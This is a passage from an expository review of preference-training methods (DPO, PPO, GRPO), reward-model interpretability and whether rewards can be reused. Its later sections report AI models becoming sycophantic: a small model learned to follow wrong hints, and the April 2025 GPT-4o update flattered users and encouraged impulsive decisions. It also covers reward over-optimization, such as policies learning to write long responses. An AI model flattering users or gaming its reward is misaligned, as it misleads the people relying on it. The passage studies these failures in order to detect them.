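In a second test, the models learned from answers on a Reddit engineering forum and then answered questions from a cooking forum. The change of subject seemed to make little difference. The Llama base model already won 61 percent of comparisons on cooking questions. After SFT on both forums and preference training on engineering, DPO won 59 percent and GRPO 61 percent.

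Part of this apparent robustness came from the judge, GPT-5-nano. Models trained on engineering answers tended to treat cooking as a problem of heat and fat, and the judge rated those answers as helpful. When Karouzos and colleagues told it to penalize answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, the win rate of a DPO policy trained only on engineering fell from 61.5 to 57.6 percent. The win rate for SFT alone fell by a similar amount, from 60.1 to 57.1 percent, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

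The third test measured safety. The preference data compared responses to requests about cybercrime, and the new requests were about violence and physical harm. An OpenAI moderation system flagged unsafe responses. The table gives the share of responses it did not flag for OLMo after SFT on both kinds of request.

| Training | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.7% | 65.7% |
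| SFT, then GRPO | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| SFT, then PPO | 36.6% | 49.5% |

DPO again has the largest gap and the best results on the new requests. GRPO and PPO barely improved on the base model even for cybercrime, so their small gaps don't mean they learned a general rule about harmful requests. The labels may be part of the problem, since they mark which of two responses is safer, not whether either is safe. With KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, 76 percent of OLMo's responses to violent requests were safe without any SFT.

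### Data from the new subject

Karouzos and colleagues found that the method mattered less than whether training included data from the new subject. They had a larger "teacher" model write responses to prompts from the new subject and treated these as preferred to the original reference responses, so the pairs needed no human annotators. SFT on the teacher's news summaries alone raised the Llama model's win rate on news to 83.4 percent, higher than any preference method achieved with only Reddit preferences. Preference training on the same material gave 78.5 percent with DPO and 80.2 percent with GRPO.

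To check whether the teacher helped just by writing better than Reddit users, Karouzos and colleagues had it summarize Reddit posts instead of news. Training on these summaries raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1 to 62.9 percent, so most of the gain to 78.5 percent came from training on news. A tenth of the teacher's news data worked about as well as all of it.

An explicit reward model didn't remove the need for teacher data. On the safety test, the Llama model trained using GRPO with a cybercrime reward model responded safely to 39.5 percent of violent requests. With teacher data for both SFT and the reward model, the rate was 95.6 percent.

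The teacher's data made the summaries more alike. About 10 percent of the resulting news summaries, compared with 0.2 percent of the human summaries, followed a template that opens with "The article discusses" and then covers what the author argues and recommends. Policies trained on fixed data scored 0.07 to 0.08 on a measure of how much a model's summaries of one text differ in meaning, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. So reinforcement learning preserved variety that DPO lost, although variety doesn't count toward win rates.

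Sometimes a developer has no data from the new subject. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adapts DPO to prepare for unknown changes without a reward model. Its loss gives extra weight to the groups in the data on which the policy does worst, slightly alters the internal representation of each prompt in the most harmful direction, and penalizes large gaps between implicit rewards in case some labels are wrong. Jian and Yang report results better than or comparable to DPO and its other robust variants. But the method assumes that the mix of responses to a given prompt stays the same, so it can't prepare a policy to judge kinds of responses that are missing from the training pairs.

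### Separating the reward model from new responses

PPO and GRPO both use an explicit reward model and new responses from the policy, so these tests can't show which of these features matters. Other designs separate the reward model from the new responses.

| Design | Explicit reward model | New responses from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | No | No |
| Reward distillation | Yes | No |
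| Online DPO where a program, a judge or the implicit reward picks the pairs | No | Yes |
| Online DPO where a reward model picks the pairs | Yes | Yes |
| PPO or GRPO with a learned reward | Yes | Yes |

A fair test of the reward model would compare two designs that use the same kind of responses, such as the two versions of online DPO. Lin and colleagues came close in an experiment with a small Gemma model, where an explicit reward picked better pairs than an implicit one. A fair test of the effect of new responses would keep the scorer the same and change only who wrote the responses and when.

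Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a test of the second kind. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that already followed instructions, and gave it requests that users had sent to ChatGPT. An explicit reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst response to each prompt. In the offline version, the model wrote all its responses before training began. In the online version, the model being trained wrote new responses at every step. Other versions updated the model that wrote the responses only once every several steps. For mathematics, a program that checked the final answer replaced the reward model.

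The first two columns show results from chat training, and the last shows results from math training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks of open-ended requests, and Math500 is a set of math problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
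| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

With the same reward model, training on new responses added 30 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. It also helped in mathematics, where there was no learned reward. Online DPO did about as well as GRPO, so the DPO loss doesn't explain why offline DPO did worse. The chat gains may be somewhat inflated, because the reward model gave higher scores to long responses and the online policies learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this by correcting for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep.

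However, these benchmarks resemble the training tasks. When Lanchantin and colleagues tested the online DPO policies on the kind of task they had not trained on, the benefit of training on new responses mostly disappeared. Chat training lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, and mathematics training raised the Arena-Hard score only from 27.8 to 34.9. Training on both tasks from the start again solved the problem, with scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

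An earlier paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also gives reasons to train on new responses. In it, Tang and others found that neither the coverage nor the quality of fixed data was enough to explain why online methods did better. Their offline policies were better than their online policies at telling which response in a pair was preferred, but worse at writing responses. A test of ranking accuracy could therefore favor the policy that writes worse responses.

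*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) argues that online training helps most when the responses with the highest learned reward lie outside the preference data. Suppose the pairs compare summaries of 20 and 30 words, and the reward model correctly extrapolates that 40 words would be better. An online policy will sometimes write 40 words, get a high score and learn to do it more often. DPO on the fixed pairs never trains on such a summary. But if the reward model is wrong about 40 words, the same process leads to over-optimization.

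### Why a reward model might help without new information

The success of online training is puzzling when the reward model has learned from the same pairs as DPO. The reward model scores the policy's new responses without any new human judgments, and it can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data did. With unlimited computing power, a developer could work out the best policy for a given reward without sampling from any policy.

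*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with models that summarize Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same preference pairs. For online DPO, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst to form a new pair. Offline and online DPO used the same loss and settings, so only the pairs differed. Online DPO clearly won more comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without additional human data.

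They then tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO trains for longer | Give offline DPO a second pass through its pairs | Online DPO still did better |
| Online DPO stays closer to the reference model | Use the same penalty for both | Online DPO still did better |
| More pairs make the best policy easier to find | Nearly triple the number of prompts for online DPO | Almost no improvement |
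| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train both on pairs from a single model | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy |

None of these tests completely rules out the explanation it was meant to check, and Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute. They also confirmed that an explicit reward was better than an implicit one at choosing among new summaries. But the explicit reward was already more accurate on pairs like those in the training data, so better generalization alone couldn't explain its advantage.

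One hypothesis is that checking a response is often simpler than writing one, and that neural networks can learn simple rules from fewer examples. For example, suppose a robot has to reach an unknown goal on a grid of 100 squares. A policy chooses one of four directions on every square, so there are about 10⁶⁰ possible policies but only 100 possible goals. A learner that first works out the goal and then plans a route only has to consider policies that are best for one of those goals, while a learner that fits the policy directly has to consider every policy. The second learner's examples may also leave the direction undetermined on squares that no example reached.

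Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF first finds a simple reward, which restricts its search to policies that are best for a simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. This is close to Ng and Russell's earlier argument that a reward is a more concise description than a behavior. But here the reward model can be as large as the policy, so the argument depends on training finding a simple reward, even if the network could represent a complicated one.

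The hypothesis is consistent with the proof that the two methods are equivalent. A logarithm is enough to calculate a reward from its optimal policy, but finding that policy from the reward requires reinforcement learning. An implicit reward has to assign value token by token, so learning one involves most of the difficulty of learning to write.

### Tests of the simple-checker hypothesis

If checking summaries is easier than writing them, a small reward model should be good enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues had reward models of different sizes choose the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

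They also looked for tasks in which checking and writing are equally hard, where the hypothesis predicts no advantage for online training. In one task, the summaries were only two words long. A policy hardly needs to plan ahead to write so little, and online DPO improved the offline DPO policy by about one percentage point at most. In the other task, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the new summary in the right order. A reward model needs the reference to check a summary by this standard, and a policy that had the reference could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement here, although a second pass of offline DPO brought a little.

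Both results fit the hypothesis, but they show only that online training stops helping when the reward model can add little, which could happen for reasons other than the complexity of checking. A reward model has no access to the human reference for a post outside its training data, so its ROUGE-L scores are probably poor, and pairs chosen with poor scores wouldn't help any policy. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement of any kind.

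Swamy and colleagues argue that implicit rewards rank pairs less accurately because writing is difficult. The Hamiltonian-cycle test by Razin and colleagues is evidence against that part of the hypothesis, but the hypothesis may still explain how well the trained policies write.

The hypothesis also predicts that DPO should catch up given enough preference data, because the pairs would eventually determine the whole policy. When Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of their dataset, online DPO kept a steady lead of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for DPO to catch up. They also expect a larger lead on tasks that require longer planning, such as conversations with several turns, but they tested only short summaries of Reddit posts. Their experiments can't show whether a simple reward helps a policy on a new subject.

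### A reward model without new responses

If a simple reward is what helps, it might also help a policy that never trains on its own responses. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, tested a method of this kind. They first fit an explicit reward model to the preference pairs, then train the policy on the same responses with this loss:

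distillation loss = ( [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] − [implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B] )²

If the reward model scores A at 2.9 and B at 2.0, the distillation loss is zero when the implicit rewards differ by 0.9. This gives the policy a finite target for the difference, which the DPO loss with a single label for each pair does not. Distillation can also use unlabelled pairs and a reward model larger than the policy.

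Fisch and colleagues tested whether this makes training more robust to biased preferences. They used a separate reward model in place of human annotators to label pairs of Reddit summaries. It labelled the longer summary as better in 61 percent of pairs that differed clearly in length. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80 percent, and scored the trained policies with the same reward model.

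When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat DPO. The best version used five reward models, each trained on pairs with a different length bias, and kept the policy from relying on any one of them. When the longer summary won more than 60 percent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Fisch and colleagues also added a penalty to ordinary DPO for moving away from the reference model, but this didn't match distillation, so the benefit of the reward model went beyond keeping the policy close to the reference model.

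Distillation's advantage over DPO almost vanished on a dataset of helpful dialogue without an artificial bias. Against the starting model, distillation from one reward model won 65.6 percent of comparisons and DPO won 64.2 percent. When the two were compared directly, each won 48.2 percent and the rest were ties. Distillation from several reward models beat DPO by 49.7 percent to 46.9 percent.

So a separate reward model can help without new responses, at least when the training pairs misrepresent what people want. The evidence is limited to length bias, which the researchers knew about when they built their five reward models. The final scores also came from a reward model that might favor policies trained with another one. On ordinary data, the reward model helped much less than new responses did in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, though the models and tasks were different. Distillation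 also passes on the reward model's scores only for responses already in the dataset, so a policy can match all of those scores and still write something the reward model would score badly.

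## What inspection of a reward can reveal

A reward model that adds little to the finished policy could still be worth keeping if people can find its faults before a policy learns them. Until recently, few developers published their reward models, so outsiders had little chance to inspect them. Now that good open ones exist, researchers have begun to examine them, and some have tried the same tests on implicit rewards.

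### Every one-word answer to a question

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Scoring every token finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without anyone having to guess which to test.

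The reward models scored words very differently. One developer had built two of them from the same preference data, one on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama version to variants of "freedom". The Gemma version gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama version gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. But the Llama version also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, below "jihadists".

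Christian and colleagues suspect that words for identity groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, so a reward model learns to penalize the words themselves. They couldn't confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

The human judgments used to check the scores came from a website where about 12,500 people had made 1.8 million comparisons between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The table shows some of the larger disagreements between the scores and these judgments among roughly 7,500 items.

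| Item | Rank by people | Average rank by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Overall, a reward model and the website's users put about 65 percent of pairs of items in the same order, and two reward models agreed on about 78 percent. A low agreement rate doesn't prove that a reward model is wrong, because the users weren't a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models did not. The rank for "Black people" is harder to excuse because it matches the low scores for identity groups in the one-word test.

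The wording of the question mattered too. Many tokens scored badly whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing ever, and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both, so the reward models don't simply store how good each thing is. When the question asked for the best thing, most of the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. Half of them did the reverse when it asked for the worst. Christian and colleagues infer that asking annotators only which response is better may leave a reward model insensitive to differences between bad responses, though they didn't test other instructions.

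Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the worst thing, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for the words' emotional tone. People's preferences don't obviously explain this pattern, and Christian and colleagues suggest it comes from the language models that developers built the reward models on.

One-word answers aren't typical of what a policy writes, so the researchers also searched for longer answers with very high or low scores by repeatedly swapping tokens. Many of the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical strings of enthusiastic words and emojis. A policy held close to its reference model would be unlikely to write them, so an extreme score doesn't by itself predict a fault in the trained policy. The study didn't train any policies to test which of its findings would carry over.

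### A bias that appears with or without a reward model

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to pretraining. It used psychologists' word lists for agency, which concerns individual goals, and communion, which concerns relationships. The researchers put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models. On positive versions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On versions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On average, a Gemma model's top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

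The underlying language models differed in the same way. Both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words, while those of Gemma gave relatively more to communion words.

Christian and colleagues then treated the two families as if one were the other after preference training. The log of the ratio between their probabilities is then an implicit reward, up to the factor beta and a constant. But the raw log ratio turned out to be a poor guide, because its largest values belonged to tokens that neither model would ever write. They corrected this by weighting each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p under the first model and q under the second:

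weighted score = ½ · (p + q) · log(q / p)

The numbers below are invented.

| Response | p | q | log(q / p) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| A stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

To test the score, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favor ten words about authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion).

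Finally, they trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two shrank early in training and then leveled off. It remained after 77,000 preference pairs, and the two came close together only after roughly 100,000. A similar experiment with a third family, Qwen, left a gap even after 100,000. Another team's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

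Defenders of a separate reward model can point out that researchers uncovered the bias by examining explicit rewards. When Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities of fine-tuned language models in 2025, they mostly found common words such as "The" and "A". Defenders of DPO can reply that the follow-up found the same bias without any reward model, once the researchers knew which words to compare or how to weight the ratios. The result also supports the third position, that a learned reward depends on how a developer obtained it, because the learned rewards differed between the two families even though the annotators' preferences were the same.

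The reply on behalf of DPO has two gaps. First, the researchers compared two unrelated model families, rather than a DPO policy with its own reference model. An implicit reward measures only what preference training changed, so a bias that the policy shares with its reference model cancels out. If both write "love" 40 percent of the time and "freedom" 10 percent, both words have an implicit reward of zero, even though the policy writes "love" four times as often. To find an inherited bias, an overseer has to look at the policy's probabilities. Under RLHF, the bias can enter twice, through the reference model and through a reward model built on the same base.

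The other gap comes from the weighting, which makes the score usable by ignoring responses that both models rarely generate. An overseer may care about those responses, such as instructions for making a weapon. An explicit reward model can score them, though not always reliably.

### Tools that look inside the network

Scoring answers shows what a reward model favors but not how it arrives at the score. An explicit reward model is convenient to inspect because its last step is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final representation. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software tools built around those weights. The model forms its final representation by adding the outputs of its parts, two per layer. Multiplying each part's output by the weights therefore divides the score exactly among the parts, in points of reward. A DPO policy has no equally convenient starting point because its implicit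 reward isn't a single weighted sum.

Nadaf applied the tools to two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In both, the parts near the end of the network seemed to contribute most of the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response. Because a part that contributes to the difference doesn't necessarily cause it, Nadaf tested for causes by replacing one part's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, rerunning the rest of the network, and measuring how much the score changed.

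The two methods gave conflicting results. In one Skywork example, a part of the last layer contributed 5.6 points to the score, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the corresponding part of the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Over three examples per model, the two rankings of parts had an average correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. That is a small sample, and changing the first layer disrupts every later layer, so a large effect there doesn't show that the preference is computed there. Still, the results are a reason not to treat an exact division of the score as an explanation of it.

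Nadaf's tests for particular biases have the same problem. Adding an internal direction associated with confidence raised Skywork's score, but so did adding the direction for hedging. When Nadaf compared finished answers, Skywork gave lower scores to the more confident ones, but the comparison used only two pairs of answers, so neither test settles what Skywork rewards.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can recognize what each feature means. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related response pairs and looked for features whose activity differed between preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o then rated how closely each of these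 features related to safety. Of the dictionary's 16,384 features, 32 passed this screening. The top-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

To check whether the features mattered, the researchers used them to score each preference pair, altered the pairs that scored highest or lowest, and trained new reward models. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench.

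| Training pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 5% flipped at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5% flipped, chosen by reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5% flipped, chosen by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| 4% removed at random | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| 4% removed, chosen by safety features | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Flipping the pairs selected by the features damaged judgments of safety but not of chat. This is good evidence that the features track something specific. The repair had a smaller effect, about 2 points. Inspection did predict the result of further training here, but only for another reward model. Shi and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of the reward models.

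### Rewards split into named criteria

A developer can build a reward model that reports several scores, rather than trying to interpret a single one. ArmoRM gives each response 19 scores for separate criteria, and a small network weights them according to the prompt.

Nadaf found that ArmoRM partly separates helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity internally. Skywork used nearly the same parts of its network to score all four, with an average overlap of 88 percent among the ten most important parts. In ArmoRM the overlap was 50 to 58 percent. However, ArmoRM's internal directions for the four qualities still pointed partly the same way, so a score named for one criterion may also reflect others.

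Sensible criteria also don't guarantee a sensible total score. ArmoRM was one of the ten models in Christian and colleagues' first study, where its highest-ranked item among thousands of things, people and concepts was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The weights on its criteria vary with the prompt, so an overseer has to examine them along with the scores. Neither study trained a policy to test whether a flaw in one criterion would reappear in the policy's behavior.

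### From the reward to the policy's behavior

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows how much an inspection of the reward could miss. The researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Across training runs, they varied how often the hint was right, from 10 to 90 percent.

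Sycophancy was measured by how much a wrong hint drew the model toward the suggested answer. When at least half the hints in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. A model that is weak at arithmetic could earn more reward in training by following those hints than by guessing, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

This reward did not favor agreement, so an overseer who used it to score agreeable and independent answers would have found no such preference. The behavior came from the reward and the prompts together, and the economists would count the prompts as part of the environment. Someone who knew the reward and how accurate the hints were could have predicted the problem, but only if they had thought to consider hints.

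### Two reward signals that reached the public

After an OpenAI update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

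Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. The combined reward then favors the flattering answer once the ratings get more than a third of the total weight. Developers could discover this before training by using the combined reward to score pairs of candid and flattering answers.

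All the checks that OpenAI describes were on the finished model. Its standard evaluations looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. OpenAI made its diagnosis afterwards and presents it as an early assessment.

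A later case was less serious but better documented. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the company noticed this while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, but did not find it alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin".

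The company then inspected the rewards, as defenders of explicit rewards recommend. It compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those for other outputs on the same task. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. Because the signals were separate, the company could identify the one at fault and remove it.

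But inspecting the reward alone couldn't have shown how far the habit would spread. Developers applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of creatures also rose without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs also became training examples for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

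In both cases the developer had explicit reward signals to examine, but users encountered the behavior first. An explicit reward protects users only if the developer tests it for the right fault in time. Testing for the goblins was easy once somebody knew which words to look for. These cases don't show that early inspection is useless, because a successful inspection leaves no incident to explain, and the public record therefore overrepresents failures.

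### What an overseer can do after DPO

With DPO, an overseer can start by reading the preference data. They could easily have looked for the creature habit by counting how often each word appears in preferred and in rejected responses. The data also exist before training begins, unlike an implicit reward.

Small faults in the data can have large effects. Shi and colleagues flipped 0.5 percent of the labels, or about 500 pairs, and their smaller reward model's safety accuracy fell from 92.3 to 83.1 percent. Someone who read 200 pairs chosen at random would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no flipped labels. Even reading every pair would not have explained why Christian and colleagues' reward models learned different values from the same pairs.

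A developer could also fit an explicit reward model to the same pairs solely for auditing, and then apply any of the tools above. Shi and colleagues used theirs in roughly this way when they ranked preference pairs. The reward model would show how one network generalizes from the annotators' choices, but the DPO policy may generalize differently, as happened in the comparisons on unfamiliar data.

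The implicit reward gets closer to what the policy itself learned. An overseer who has both the policy and the reference model can write pairs of candid and flattering answers and check which gained probability. The result may depend on the phrasing, since Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards rank paraphrases less accurately than explicit ones. Testing each pair in several wordings would be safer. Even then, the test wouldn't show how often the policy flatters.

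The remaining option is to compare behavior before and after training. This could have caught both the dependence on hints and the spread of the goblins, neither of which was visible in the reward alone. Soubki and colleagues show that the comparison can be made precise with an equation from evolutionary biology. Give each response a trait score s, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

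change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

where the covariance is over responses from the earlier model. If 20 percent of responses flatter, and training makes each of those 1.5 times as likely, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, and flattery rises to 30 percent. In their arithmetic experiment, estimates of this kind closely tracked the sycophancy that they measured separately.

The derivation doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it also applies to DPO. If the earlier model is the reference model, the log of ω is DPO's implicit reward divided by beta. But Soubki and colleagues compared successive checkpoints, which differ only slightly. Between the start and end of a long training run, a few responses that the earlier model rarely wrote could account for most of the change, and a sample might contain none of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*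 (2026) presents a related framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

Developers who use RLHF also need before-and-after comparisons, which have the same limits for them. A sample of 500 responses has a 61 percent chance of missing a behavior that occurs once in a thousand responses. Developers also have to choose which traits to measure. OpenAI compared the new GPT-4o with the old one on many measures before release, but sycophancy wasn't one of them.

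## Whether a reward can be reused

A reward model can stay useful after the training run it was built for. Razin and colleagues list other uses, such as choosing the best of several responses, filtering training data and labelling pairs for DPO. A developer could also train a later model against the same reward model, or use it to monitor a deployed model. An implicit reward can in principle do all of this, but the developer has to keep and run two language models instead of one network.

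### What each use requires

| Use | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses | Run the reward model on each response | Run the reference model on each response, and the policy too unless it wrote the responses and the developer saved their probabilities |
| Filtering training data | Run the reward model on each example | Run both language models on each example |
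| Labelling fresh responses | Run the reward model on each response | Run both, and keep a copy of the policy as it was when DPO ended |
| Training a later model | Load the reward model beside the new policy and its reference model | Load the old policy and the old reference model beside the new ones |
| Monitoring | Score a sample of answers | Score them with an earlier policy and its reference model |

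A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter to read one token. Suppose a prompt and response total 1,000 tokens and every network has 8 billion parameters. An explicit reward then takes 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 16 trillion operations, and an implicit reward takes 32 trillion. On a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, scoring one response takes 0.04 seconds with the explicit reward and 0.08 seconds with the implicit one. Scoring a million responses takes about 11 hours and 22 hours, respectively. At two bytes per parameter, the networks take up 16 gigabytes of memory for the explicit reward and 32 for the implicit one.

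The difference can be much larger, because DPO's implicit reward comes from two networks the size of the policy, while Swamy and colleagues found that an explicit reward model can be much smaller. If a reward model with 8 billion parameters is good enough for a policy with 70 billion, scoring with the policy's own implicit reward takes 17.5 times as much compute. A developer could train a small model with DPO just for scoring, but would then be keeping a separate network.

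When the developer also has to generate the responses, scoring takes only part of the computing time. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, measured the total time needed to write several solutions to each math problem and score them with 8-billion-parameter models. An implicit reward raised the total by 50 percent when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, but by only 10 percent when a 70-billion-parameter model did.

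A deployed policy's own implicit reward is a poor way to monitor the quality of its answers because it measures drift from the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it equals beta times the KL divergence from the reference model, which grows as the policy moves away, whether the answers get better or worse. An explicit reward model can also be misleading for monitoring if the policy has over-optimized it.

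### Explicit rewards on other models

Malik and colleagues tested two of these uses with RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. They first tested whether the benchmark predicts how well a reward model chooses responses on other tasks. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 series wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average score of the responses it picked was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones got so many answers right that their responses differed little in quality. The correlation may therefore be lower for the models that developers use now.

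They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models, five of which are shown in the table. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
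| Tulu 3 | Tulu, a poor model | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model built on Llama was the best at choosing responses, but PPO against it barely improved the policy. Two other Llama-based reward models did little better, with policy scores of 55.8 and 56.4. Nine Tulu-based reward models, with benchmark scores from 50 to 69, all brought the policy to about 60. Reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, led to policy scores in between. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap for the Llama-based models.

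Other benchmarks were no better at predicting the PPO results. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of RLHF.

The two families in this test, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, come from the same pretrained model, so differences in later training were enough to spoil the transfer. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so they didn't test PPO with a more distant family. All 17 reward models were explicit, so the experiment can't show whether an implicit reward would transfer better or worse.

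Malik and colleagues found on 977 prompts that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, which may be part of the cause. A Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu policy toward Llama's style instead of better answers, but they didn't test this explanation.

They advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe rather than reuse the trained model. This counts against the view that a reward model is a portable description of what people want, since reward models stopped working well when the policy came from a different line of training. The reward model and the policy don't have to start from exactly the same model, however. Two of the successful reward models started from a later version of Tulu 3 than the policy did, and NVIDIA has used one Nemotron model's reward model to train another Nemotron model. PPO's benefit over DPO was also small. The best PPO policy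 averaged 60.7, while Tulu 3's DPO model, which was trained on one of the same preference datasets, averaged 60.3.

### Rewards in other languages

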